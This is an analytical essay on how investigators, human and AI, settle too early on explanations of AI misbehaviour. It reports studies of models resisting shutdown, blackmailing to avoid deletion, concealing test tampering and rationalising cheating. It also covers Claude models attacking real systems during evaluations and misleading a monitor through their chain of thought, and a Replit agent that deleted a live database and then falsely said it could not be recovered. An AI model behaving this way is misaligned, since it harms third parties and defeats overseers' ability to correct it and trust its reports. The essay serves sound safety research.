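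The two groups therefore agree on much of the cause. People in the comments on DeepMind's study debated what follows from it. One commenter argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that certain steps, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. On this view, the model understood that a shutdown would get in its way but gave more weight to an explicit order. One of the researchers replied that the results could be explained by a narrow version of this idea, in which a model avoids shutdown for the sake of the task it has just received, without assuming a general tendency toward self-preservation.

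The commenter thought the narrow version was dangerous enough, since a model could conclude anew in every session that staying on would help. Their underlying disagreement was about whether people can control a model's goals with written instructions. If they can, a rule that shutdown always comes first would remove much of the danger. The commenter doubted that anyone could list in advance every harmful shortcut a capable model might find.

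### How each explanation can become fixed

Suppose an investigator starts by assuming that a model disabled a shutdown script because it has a survival drive. When a clearer prompt brings full compliance, she concludes that the instruction suppressed the drive. When the model accepts shutdown after finishing its work, she concludes that it is hiding the drive. Any of these interpretations could be true, but a hypothesis that can be adjusted to fit all three results no longer predicts what the model will do.

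A colleague who starts by assuming the instructions were ambiguous can get stuck in the same way. Each time a model resists, he says the prompt wasn't clear enough and writes a stronger one. When a wording works, he takes that as proof that the earlier ones were unclear. He could explain Grok 4's 67% this way as easily as its 2%. To make "it was confused" falsifiable, he would have to say before the test what the model had misunderstood and which change should correct it.

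The explanation "ambiguous instructions" also leaves open what was ambiguous. Another commenter on the DeepMind study objected that the original warning had been fairly clear, arguing that someone taking a math quiz who had been told to let a visitor take their pen would not hide it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because easy problems followed by a dramatic warning look like part of a game.

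There was some support for this. Among runs where Gemini failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of those with no advance instruction and 89% of those with one. But mistaking the disabling of the script for the puzzle is a different problem from being unsure which of two instructions takes priority. Ranking the instructions might resolve that uncertainty without correcting the mistake about the puzzle.

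Wrongly suspecting a model is also a practical risk. In a blinded exercise in December 2025, a human team flagged all three harmless models in its set.

### Concealment and blackmail

Changing one detail can reveal an unexpected motive. Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek R1 a simple math test and asked it to report anything suspicious. In a file of notes, a supposed earlier instance of R1 claimed to have made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs.

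One simple explanation was that R1 didn't realize the question covered the notes. The researchers tested this by changing the notes to say that the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood the question. Another explanation, which seemed more likely, was that R1 objected to weapons. To test this, the researchers kept the weapons but attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing employee. Concealment fell sixfold, to 7.4%, whereas an ethical objection should have kept it about as high. In the other models they tested, concealment fell by at most half.

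R1 might have treated its own notes as more reliable than an employee's, but its chain of thought expressed doubt about the notes at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%). Aditya and Gerson concluded that R1 acted to stay consistent with what it took to be its own earlier decision. R1 often wrote that it was the same model and so should do the same thing.

That conclusion is plausible but incomplete. When the researchers repeatedly removed sentences about the earlier instance's identity as R1 wrote them, concealment fell only to 33.0%, well above 7.4%. Either those sentences capture just part of R1's reasoning, or the employee version changed something besides identity, a general risk with counterfactual edits. Loyalty to the earlier instance would also look much like consistency in R1's behavior.

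In the blackmail case, editing the prompt shows more about what triggers the behavior than about the motive. In the scenario Thorstad describes, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Hopman and colleagues studied blackmail under threat of deletion and found that it depended heavily on one line in the prompt, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts that removing the line cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%.

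The drop has at least two explanations. The model may have taken the line as an instruction to play an agent that puts its own goals first, so that the blackmail was a kind of obedience. Or the model may already have been disposed to protect its goals, and the line made it notice the threat. Macar and colleagues found that sentences of self-preservation reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. But the model still blackmailed in 18% of runs without the line. The edit also can't show whether a model that blackmails someone here is unethical in general. People draw that conclusion about a human blackmailer because human character is fairly stable across situations, and they have less reason to assume this of a model.

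### Anthropic's changing account of real intrusions

These experiments took place in artificial settings, but in July 2026 Anthropic had to explain harm that three of its Claude models had done to real organizations. The models had been taking cybersecurity tests that required them to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its target. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's systems.

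Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, mainly because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. But it also reported that Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and had then convinced itself that the internet was simulated.

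A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the operational one: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, after a fuller assessment, Anthropic withdrew its confident statement about the models' beliefs. It said it should not have relied only on what the models had written, and it described their behavior as misaligned.

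The evidence on Mythos 5 was the most extensive. The investigators showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each output the model had seen during the incident, without context. Those instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only about 1% during the incident. It had mostly treated the outputs as parts of the simulation. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

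That gap probably overstates the bias. The model in the incident had read a prompt saying that it had no internet access, so it was reasonable to discount some odd signs. Discounting them becomes harder to defend as they accumulate, and this run lasted more than 1,800 actions.

In a second, more telling experiment, the investigators added evidence that the internet was real and reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. If belief in a simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the planned upload completely, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of reruns.

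Anthropic suspected that momentum played a part. A reminder to stay within the task made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

The other two models had behaved in outwardly similar ways for different reasons. When asked during the attack, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of answers that its target was a real company and in 75% that it had authorization. It engaged with the company's site in about 69% of unedited reruns. Adding a record that the company had existed for years barely changed that rate, so a better argument that the target was real would not have stopped Opus 4.7. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

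The research model had at least investigated whether the internet was real, though it reached the wrong answer. In July the company was somewhat reassured that this model, its newest, had stopped once it recognized a real company, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. In the September reruns, which started from the same point, the model backed off within 10 turns only 5.5% of the time. These results suggest that the earlier outcome was luck. However, the model may have persisted partly because it had no way to quit. When the investigators changed the instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so soon after its original target went down.

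### What Anthropic could not exclude

The September assessment left open whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. The company also used interpretability tools, which are meant to read a model's internal activity. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real, but the tool can produce false descriptions. It also sometimes described the model as "building a justification", which may just be an accurate description of text that argues for a conclusion.

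The other methods had limits too. The model's answers depended on how the investigators asked the question. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when they described the question as private. In the reruns, harmful steps earlier in the transcript may have encouraged the model to continue. AI graders classified most of the results, and staff could not check them all. The company said its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

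The investigators did not find a single root cause either. They think leaving out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure was a mistake and probably contributed. They also suggest a more innocent source for part of the bias. Many training tasks are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. That habit could produce the same strained arguments as a wish to keep attacking, but it would not explain why making the danger more obvious changed Mythos 5's behavior so little.

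Evidence from a separate incident supports the September account over the July one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced results.

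Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. This advice is relevant to the shutdown dispute, where Gemini's resistance seemed more innocent because it suspected it was facing a puzzle. Gemini was right, but a model can use the same suspicion to excuse an attack on real systems, as Mythos 5 did.

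A model's explanation can also mislead the AI systems monitoring it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the chain of thought was removed.

Anthropic changed its explanation within about six weeks, so the July account was an early frame rather than a fixated one. Anthropic was still more confident in it than its own evidence allowed. The new frame needs the same scrutiny, which is one reason to welcome the independent investigation METR has agreed to carry out. "Biased reasoning" could become another explanation that fits everything, and some of the evidence for it is weak. For example, the research model at least partly admitted bias in every answer it gave about its earlier reasoning, but the investigators had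 first told it that it had explained away the signs of a real environment, and then asked whether that was biased.

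## How AI assistants strengthen the explanation a person already holds

The research model's admissions of bias are hard to interpret because chatbots tend to support what the user already believes, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites experiments in which Wang and colleagues added a simple opinion to a question, such as "I believe the answer is X". When the opinion was wrong, models from seven families agreed with it 64% of the time on average.

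An investigator who knows that assistants tend to agree with users can discount open agreement. She is less likely to notice when an assistant has shown her mainly the evidence that suits her explanation, or when a confident diagnosis is wrong even though it cites sources. If she questions the target model, its answer may depend on how she asks.

### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that selected evidence can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Imagine that the engineer investigating the deleted monitoring code has several explanations in mind and gives each a probability. She picks one as her guess, with more probable explanations more likely to be picked, and tells the assistant. It replies with a piece of evidence, *d*, and she updates the probability of each explanation, *h*, using Bayes' rule:

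new p(*h*) = p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h*) / p(*d*)

Here p(*d* | *h*) is how probable the evidence would be if *h* were true. The bottom term, p(*d*), is how probable she considers the evidence overall. It is the average of p(*d* | *h*) across her explanations, weighted by how strongly she believes each one.

An unbiased assistant ignores the investigator's guess and draws the evidence from what really happened. Over many rounds, she comes to favor the explanation that best predicts that evidence. If the true explanation is on her list, the probability she assigns to it approaches 100%.

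A sycophantic assistant instead produces the kind of evidence the investigator would expect to see if her guess were right. She doesn't know this, so she updates in the same way. But the chance of her receiving any particular piece of evidence now depends only on her guess, which is drawn from her own beliefs, so that chance is exactly p(*d*). Her average new belief is the result of Bayes' rule for each piece of evidence, multiplied by the chance of that evidence and summed. The two p(*d*) terms cancel, which leaves her old p(*h*). The real cause of the deletion no longer appears in the calculation, so the conversation brings people, on average, no closer to the truth.

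That average doesn't show what happens to an individual who keeps offering the same guess. She keeps receiving evidence selected to fit it, and she becomes increasingly certain of it whether or not it is right.

Suppose that 80% of the passages in a confused agent's log look innocent, compared with 40% in a subversive agent's log. An engineer starts 80% sure that an agent was confused, but it was subversive. If an unbiased assistant shows her ten passages from the log, about four will look innocent and six suspicious, and her confidence in confusion will fall to about 8%. If a sycophantic assistant picks ten passages to match her guess, about eight will look innocent, and her confidence will rise to 99%.

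Every passage could be genuine, and her arithmetic is right both times, but she wrongly assumes that the assistant sampled the log fairly. If she knew that the assistant would have shown her mostly innocent passages whatever the agent had done, she would give them a likelihood ratio of 1 and stay at 80%.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural guess is the narrower "even numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences after the first.

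The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. Four of the groups compare as follows.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
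| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to validate participants' thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but gave it no instructions on how to choose sequences. Of this group, 11.8% found the rule.

The unmodified chatbot therefore did no better than either of the deliberately sycophantic ones. Batista and Griffiths describe it as statistically equivalent to the version that confirmed people's guesses. That claim is weak for discovery rates, because their test allowed a difference of almost 12 percentage points and the two groups scored only 6% and 8%. The gap between the unmodified chatbot and random sequences is much clearer, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. More people also dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating (16%, against 2% of those whose guesses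 the chatbot confirmed).

Confidence fell sharply among people who saw random sequences, which was appropriate because most of them still had the wrong rule. Among people who failed to find the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in those who saw confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 points in those who saw contradictory ones.

Contradiction made people less sure, but it didn't clearly help them find the answer, since the difference between 14.1% and 8.4% could easily be chance. One possible reason is that the chatbot contradicted only the part of the guess that people had stated. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", it might offer 2-8-14, which still rises in equal steps. A random sequence such as 40-12-6 breaks assumptions that the person may not have noticed making. An investigator who asks an assistant to argue against her explanation could have the same problem.

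The experiment doesn't establish that the unmodified chatbot was sycophantic in the sense of adapting its answers to each user's beliefs. After 2-4-6, a sequence like 8-10-12 is the obvious continuation, and a chatbot that offered it to everyone would confirm the most common guess without responding to what anyone believed. Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible causes, including training on human ratings that reward agreement and a tendency to read a request for help as a request for verification. The effect on the user could be the same whatever the cause.

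Looking for examples that fit a guess is often sensible, particularly when the behavior is rare. It failed here because the natural guess was a narrower version of the true rule, so every example that fit the guess also fit the rule. The same problem can arise when investigating an AI. The engineer may think that the coding agent deletes monitoring code when someone asks it to speed up a program, while in fact it deletes monitoring code whenever it can. If her assistant proposes five more speed-up tasks, she will see five more deletions that fit both explanations. To tell the explanations apart, she needs a task that has nothing to do with speed.

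The participants were not experts, had little at stake and typically finished in about five minutes, so the size of the effect may not be the same for professional investigators, who can also read the log themselves. The mathematical argument applies to professionals more readily because it doesn't depend on carelessness or a wish to be right. It applies whenever an investigator treats an assistant's selection as a fair sample, and someone with more than a thousand long transcripts, as METR had, can check only a small part of that selection.

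### Confident wrong advice

An assistant can also give people a wrong explanation that they had not thought of. Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors handle this in a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional sources.

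Half the doctors received the chatbot's recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research.

Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the whole loss came from those cases, the effect in them was about twice the average.

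Training in AI evidently did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap could be due to good advice helping rather than bad advice hurting. The final scores also can't show whether doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis or never formed one.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded doctors' answers before and after they saw the AI's. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries, nearly half with ten or more years of experience after specialist training, each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from an AI system that cites medical sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

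With the AI's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. When they disagreed with the AI, their response depended heavily on whether its sources seemed to support it.

| Situation | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
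| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the sources was reasonable, because the AI was right about 93% of the time when most of the doctors rating a question found a supportive source, and about 66% of the time otherwise. That made wrong answers with seemingly supportive sources more dangerous. The bottom row comes from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. A doctor who already doubted her own answer may have judged the AI's sources more favorably.

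The same data contain something close to fixation. In 61 of the 171 cases where the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor did not adopt the correct answer on the screen. A person can keep a wrong explanation even when an assistant gives the right one. But it was not necessarily unreasonable for doctors to sometimes reject the AI's answer, since they could not know when it was right.

When someone is investigating a model, a quotation from the log works like a citation. An engineer can confirm that a quoted line about latency is real and then trust the assistant's explanation too much, even though the line fits subversion about as well as it fits that explanation.

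### What wrong explanations do to understanding

An AI system's explanations may not help people catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of each recommendation did not eliminate the harm. The paper also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

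Wrong explanations can also leave people worse at a task once they stop using the AI. Spitzer and colleagues, in a study reviewed in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), asked people to identify architectural styles with AI help. Participants who had read incorrect explanations did worse both with the AI and later on their own. In a similar experiment on identifying birds, incorrect explanations harmed non-experts the most, which is some evidence that knowledge of the subject protects people.

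Baer and colleagues deliberately removed that protection by inventing both the graphs in their study and the rule for classifying them, so nobody could rely on intuition. They showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with highlighting to indicate which part of each graph the AI had used. The highlighting overlapped with the part that actually mattered by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants had to predict the AI's decisions.

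People with 70% or 55% correct highlighting predicted less accurately than people with fully correct highlighting. The results for 85% were inconclusive, and accuracy did not drop further from 70% to 55%. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance.

In exploratory findings, some participants predicted the AI's decisions well but described the wrong rule when asked what it had used, so an investigator can predict an AI's behavior correctly and still have the wrong explanation. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to how well they predicted only when the highlighting was fully correct. When the explanation was flawed, feeling that they understood the AI was little evidence that they did.

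These participants were somewhat like someone investigating a new model, who also has little reliable intuition about how it works. Unlike the participants, though, an investigator can usually run experiments.

### When AI help improves diagnosis

Several studies have found that AI advice does more good than harm. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed cases better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which AI help corrected 9.1% of 5,264 assessments of lung specimens by pathologists, while accuracy fell in 0.6%.

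Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave doctors access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement in their diagnostic reasoning, even though the chatbot did well by itself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 AI-assisted judgments by pathology experts about whether the proportion of tumor cells in a sample was above or below 25%. The experts reversed their first judgment to follow the AI 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgment in 38. Under time pressure, the rate of such mistakes stayed at about 7%, but they seemed to become more severe.

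Whether following an AI's advice does more good than harm depends largely on how often the AI is right when the person is wrong. Medical researchers can measure this because their test cases have known answers, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI assistants explaining why another model misbehaved. If a company's assistant usually finds the right explanation, following it will help on average, as it did for the dermatologists. But the company can't tell how often the assistant is right from how convincing its explanations are.

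The medical studies show that professional knowledge is not enough to prevent people from adopting wrong advice. They are less informative about how long the error would last, because participants typically gave a final answer and moved on. An investigator may work on one incident for weeks, which gives her more chances to find the error but also more time to build on it.

### Asking the target model to explain itself

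An investigator can also ask the target model to explain its behavior. In one of Aditya and Gerson's test environments, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 in at most 15 guesses. After each wrong guess, a program told it whether the number was higher or lower, but these hints were wrong 30% of the time, so 15 guesses were too few to find the number reliably. The program's code also revealed which file contained the number. In 76.8% of runs the model cheated, typically by reading that file.

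After runs in which the model had cheated, the researchers continued the conversation and asked whether its solution had been legitimate. Of its 20 answers, 16 were yes. When they asked the same question in new conversations, presenting a transcript or description of the run as though it concerned someone else, none of the answers were yes.

Aditya and Gerson take the contrast as a sign that the model had rationalized its shortcut, since it could evidently recognize that the shortcut was illegitimate. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the change of person may not be the only cause of the contrast. The first question came at the end of a run in which the model had often written hundreds of paragraphs of reasoning. The second asked the model to judge someone else's work, which may invite criticism. With 20 answers, the true rate behind the 80% could also plausibly be anywhere from about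 58% to 92%.

A model's answer could strengthen an investigator's existing frame. If she thinks the model misunderstood the rules, she can ask it and will probably hear that it considered opening the file a fair solution. A colleague who suspects deliberate cheating can show the transcript to a fresh copy of the model and hear that the conduct was plainly illegitimate. Neither answer reveals what the model treated as legitimate when it opened the file.

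The researchers also asked a tougher question, telling the model that they had no logs, that they were conducting a security audit, and that an illegitimate solution would lead to disqualification. In 4 of 20 answers, the model falsely claimed to have found the number by binary search. Aditya and Gerson think this shows that the model, on reflection, regarded its solution as deceptive, but they caution that it doesn't show deceptive intent at the time. An investigator who really had no logs might have recorded the binary search as fact.

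### When self-reports are useful

In the same study's experiments, ethical concerns had the largest effect on whether Kimi K2.5 warned investors about the company's client. The model's own rankings of five possible motives agreed with this result, most often putting human rights first. But when the researchers had it write a justification each time it edited the email, it cited protecting investors and complying with the law more often than ethics. Someone who read only the justifications could have identified the wrong main cause.

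The researchers also asked the model why it had chosen to tell investors. In all 70 answers, the model chose the option that it wanted to protect them from acting on incomplete information, rather than the option that they could hold the company to account. This matched the earlier finding that it disclosed more to people with money at stake. But the researchers had written the options after forming that hypothesis, so they treated the answers only as supporting evidence.

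A model can be wrong about its own reasons because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, it generates an explanation by the same process that generates its other answers, without special access to how that process worked. The paper adds that sycophancy can also produce coherent but misleading reasons. Asking for an explanation can change the behavior an investigator wants to explain.

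Self-explanations can still be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that people predicted a model's answers to altered questions more accurately and more confidently after reading its explanation of the original answer. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the questions.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested self-explanations more directly by asking models to edit a text in a way that would change their own decision about it, then checking whether the decision changed. Larger models did this more successfully, which suggests that self-explanations may improve as models do. But one prompting method produced edits that looked more like human reasoning and were less likely to change the decision. An investigator who picks the explanation that sounds most sensible could therefore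 pick a less accurate one.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was several days into building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to freeze all changes. As Lemkin tried to deal with the damage, the agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data by rolling the app back to an earlier version.

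In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called recovery impossible and said it had destroyed all versions of the database. The rollback worked when he tried it. The Stack noted that Replit's introductory documentation already stated that a rollback reversed database changes. Lemkin had believed a claim he could have checked by reading the documentation or trying the feature.

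He had reason to believe the agent, which had made the change and so seemed best placed to know what was recoverable. It was also admitting to a disaster, which people seldom do falsely. That doesn't make a model's confession credible, because an angry user's questions can prompt a confession just as a friendly user's questions can prompt praise.

The agent also offered a motive, saying that it "panicked" when the database appeared to be empty, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr's own account states that the agent tried to conceal what it had done and "lied" about it. But we would also expect a false statement about recovery from an agent that didn't know about the rollback feature. Fortune reports that Lemkin considered both possibilities. The successful rollback proved the statement false, but it didn't show whether the agent had lied or was unaware of the feature.

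This case involved one user of a commercial product, so it shows that such an error can happen but not how often. A professional investigator would probably have checked the documentation sooner. She would have had more trouble checking the claim about panic, since no document or recovery feature could settle it. Anthropic's July account of the Claude intrusions shows that experts can also put too much trust in what a model writes about itself.

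## How AI investigator agents settle on explanations too early

An investigator agent can run its own tests instead of relying on what the target model says. But it chooses those tests with some explanation in mind, as a person does, and it can run many of them without questioning that explanation.

The agent starts with an assignment, some material such as a transcript, and tools for questioning the target, rerunning it or examining its internal activity. It forms one or more hypotheses, picks a test, reads the result and revises its hypotheses. It repeats this until it has an answer or reaches a limit, then writes a report. To investigate the deleted monitoring code, it might remove the request for speed, rerun the task 30 times and count how often the code still disappears.

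Some developers design agents to consider alternative explanations throughout an investigation. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out what individual parts of a language model do. In each round it analyzes the latest results, writes down three to five plausible hypotheses and proposes new experiments, with a reason for each. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per part.

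To see whether this helped, the researchers gave the same underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, a fixed batch of experimental results and asked it to explain them in a single pass. The agent, which designed and ran its own experiments, did about as well as the single pass, with no consistent advantage. The comparison tests the agent's whole loop, so it can't show whether listing several hypotheses made a difference.

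### Fixation in a hidden-goal exercise

In July 2025, Anthropic described an investigator agent that tended to fixate on early hypotheses. The company tested it on an exercise that Marks and colleagues had designed for people. In the exercise, researchers train a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, and investigators try to find the goal. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams succeeded. Anthropic's agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, it found the goal in 13% of runs.

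In one successful run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often. The agent confirmed this and wrote "BINGO!" A real quirk like this can be a clue to the hidden goal or a distraction, and an agent that treats its first confirmed finding as the answer may stop before finding out which it is.

Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%. Parallel runs can help if most runs fail because of an unlucky first guess and that guess varies from run to run. If each run independently has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − 0.87ⁿ, which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten.

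Ten runs would produce about one correct report and nine wrong ones, so the correct explanation would rarely win a vote. To identify it, the person or agent combining the reports has to compare their evidence or run further tests.

Pooling fails when the runs share an error. Suppose ten agents read the same misleading summary of an incident, and each has a 60% chance of settling on the same wrong explanation. About six reports will agree on it, and a reader will probably trust it more than if she had seen only one. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they have the same training and often receive the same prompt and incomplete logs. Adding runs corrects for chance differences between them, but it can't supply an explanation that none of them would consider.

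The 13% and 42% figures may not carry over to other investigations. Anthropic used the same exercise to develop the agent and to test it. It took steps to limit the effect of this, but warned that the results might be unrepresentative. The agent also had trouble keeping track of a long investigation, so fixation probably doesn't account for every failed run. The term "fixating" may cover both agents that never looked for contrary evidence and agents that found it and ignored it.

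### Why better tools may not help

An experiment with one hidden goal is a small test, but AuditBench, the set of 56 models with planted behaviors, let Sheshadri and colleagues compare 13 tool setups across many targets. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have behaviors such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems, and then trained them not to confess.

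The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each target 16 times with each setup. In each run, the researchers kept prompting it to continue until it had written 25,000 tokens, then asked for ten guesses. They counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

Three of the tools get unusual text from the target. Prefilling makes the target begin a reply with words the agent has chosen, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue a passage outside any conversation. The agent could use these tools directly, or a second model could write a varied set of prompts for the agent.

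| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used directly | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

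The researchers use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an agent learns from it. The gap exists partly because agents neglect useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When agents used prefilling, they often chose words the target would probably have said anyway.

Tools can also distract an agent. Petri had already held conversations with each target, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read summaries of these conversations probed the target themselves only about a third as often as agents that didn't. Half of the agents that read the summaries used their probes to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.

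The summaries helped with some behaviors. Agents that had them identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But they identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without the summaries. The Petri summaries had in effect given the agents a frame, which made them more likely to find the behaviors it covered and to miss the others. The tool for making targets more honest often led them to admit to misalignment they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads.

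Finally, an agent can see the right evidence and fail to draw the right conclusion. One target became much more enthusiastic as conversations went on. Petri's summaries described this escalation directly, but agents misread it as sycophancy. Another target faked programming solutions. An interpretability tool pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents followed up with generic questions about puzzles and code.

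Tools still helped a lot in some cases. In one version of a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 14 or 15 with each of several tools. But on the hardest group of targets, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 added tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The experiment probably understates how much early commitment would matter in a real investigation. The agent couldn't stop early, and it could list nine wrong explanations alongside the right one, whereas someone writing an incident report usually has to favor one. In other ways the results may be too pessimistic, because a stronger investigator might ignore the distractions. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that most of their results come from a single base model.

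### How often language models commit too soon

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) measured premature commitment more directly in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, though for a different kind of problem. They gave six openly available language models alerts from simulated failures in two cloud computing systems. Each failure had a single known cause, but its symptoms could appear far from the faulty component. The models had to submit three ranked explanations.

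The researchers compared three ways of working. In the first, the model received everything at once and answered in a single pass. In the second, it used tools and decided what to do next after each result. In the third, it wrote a plan before starting and adjusted it along the way.

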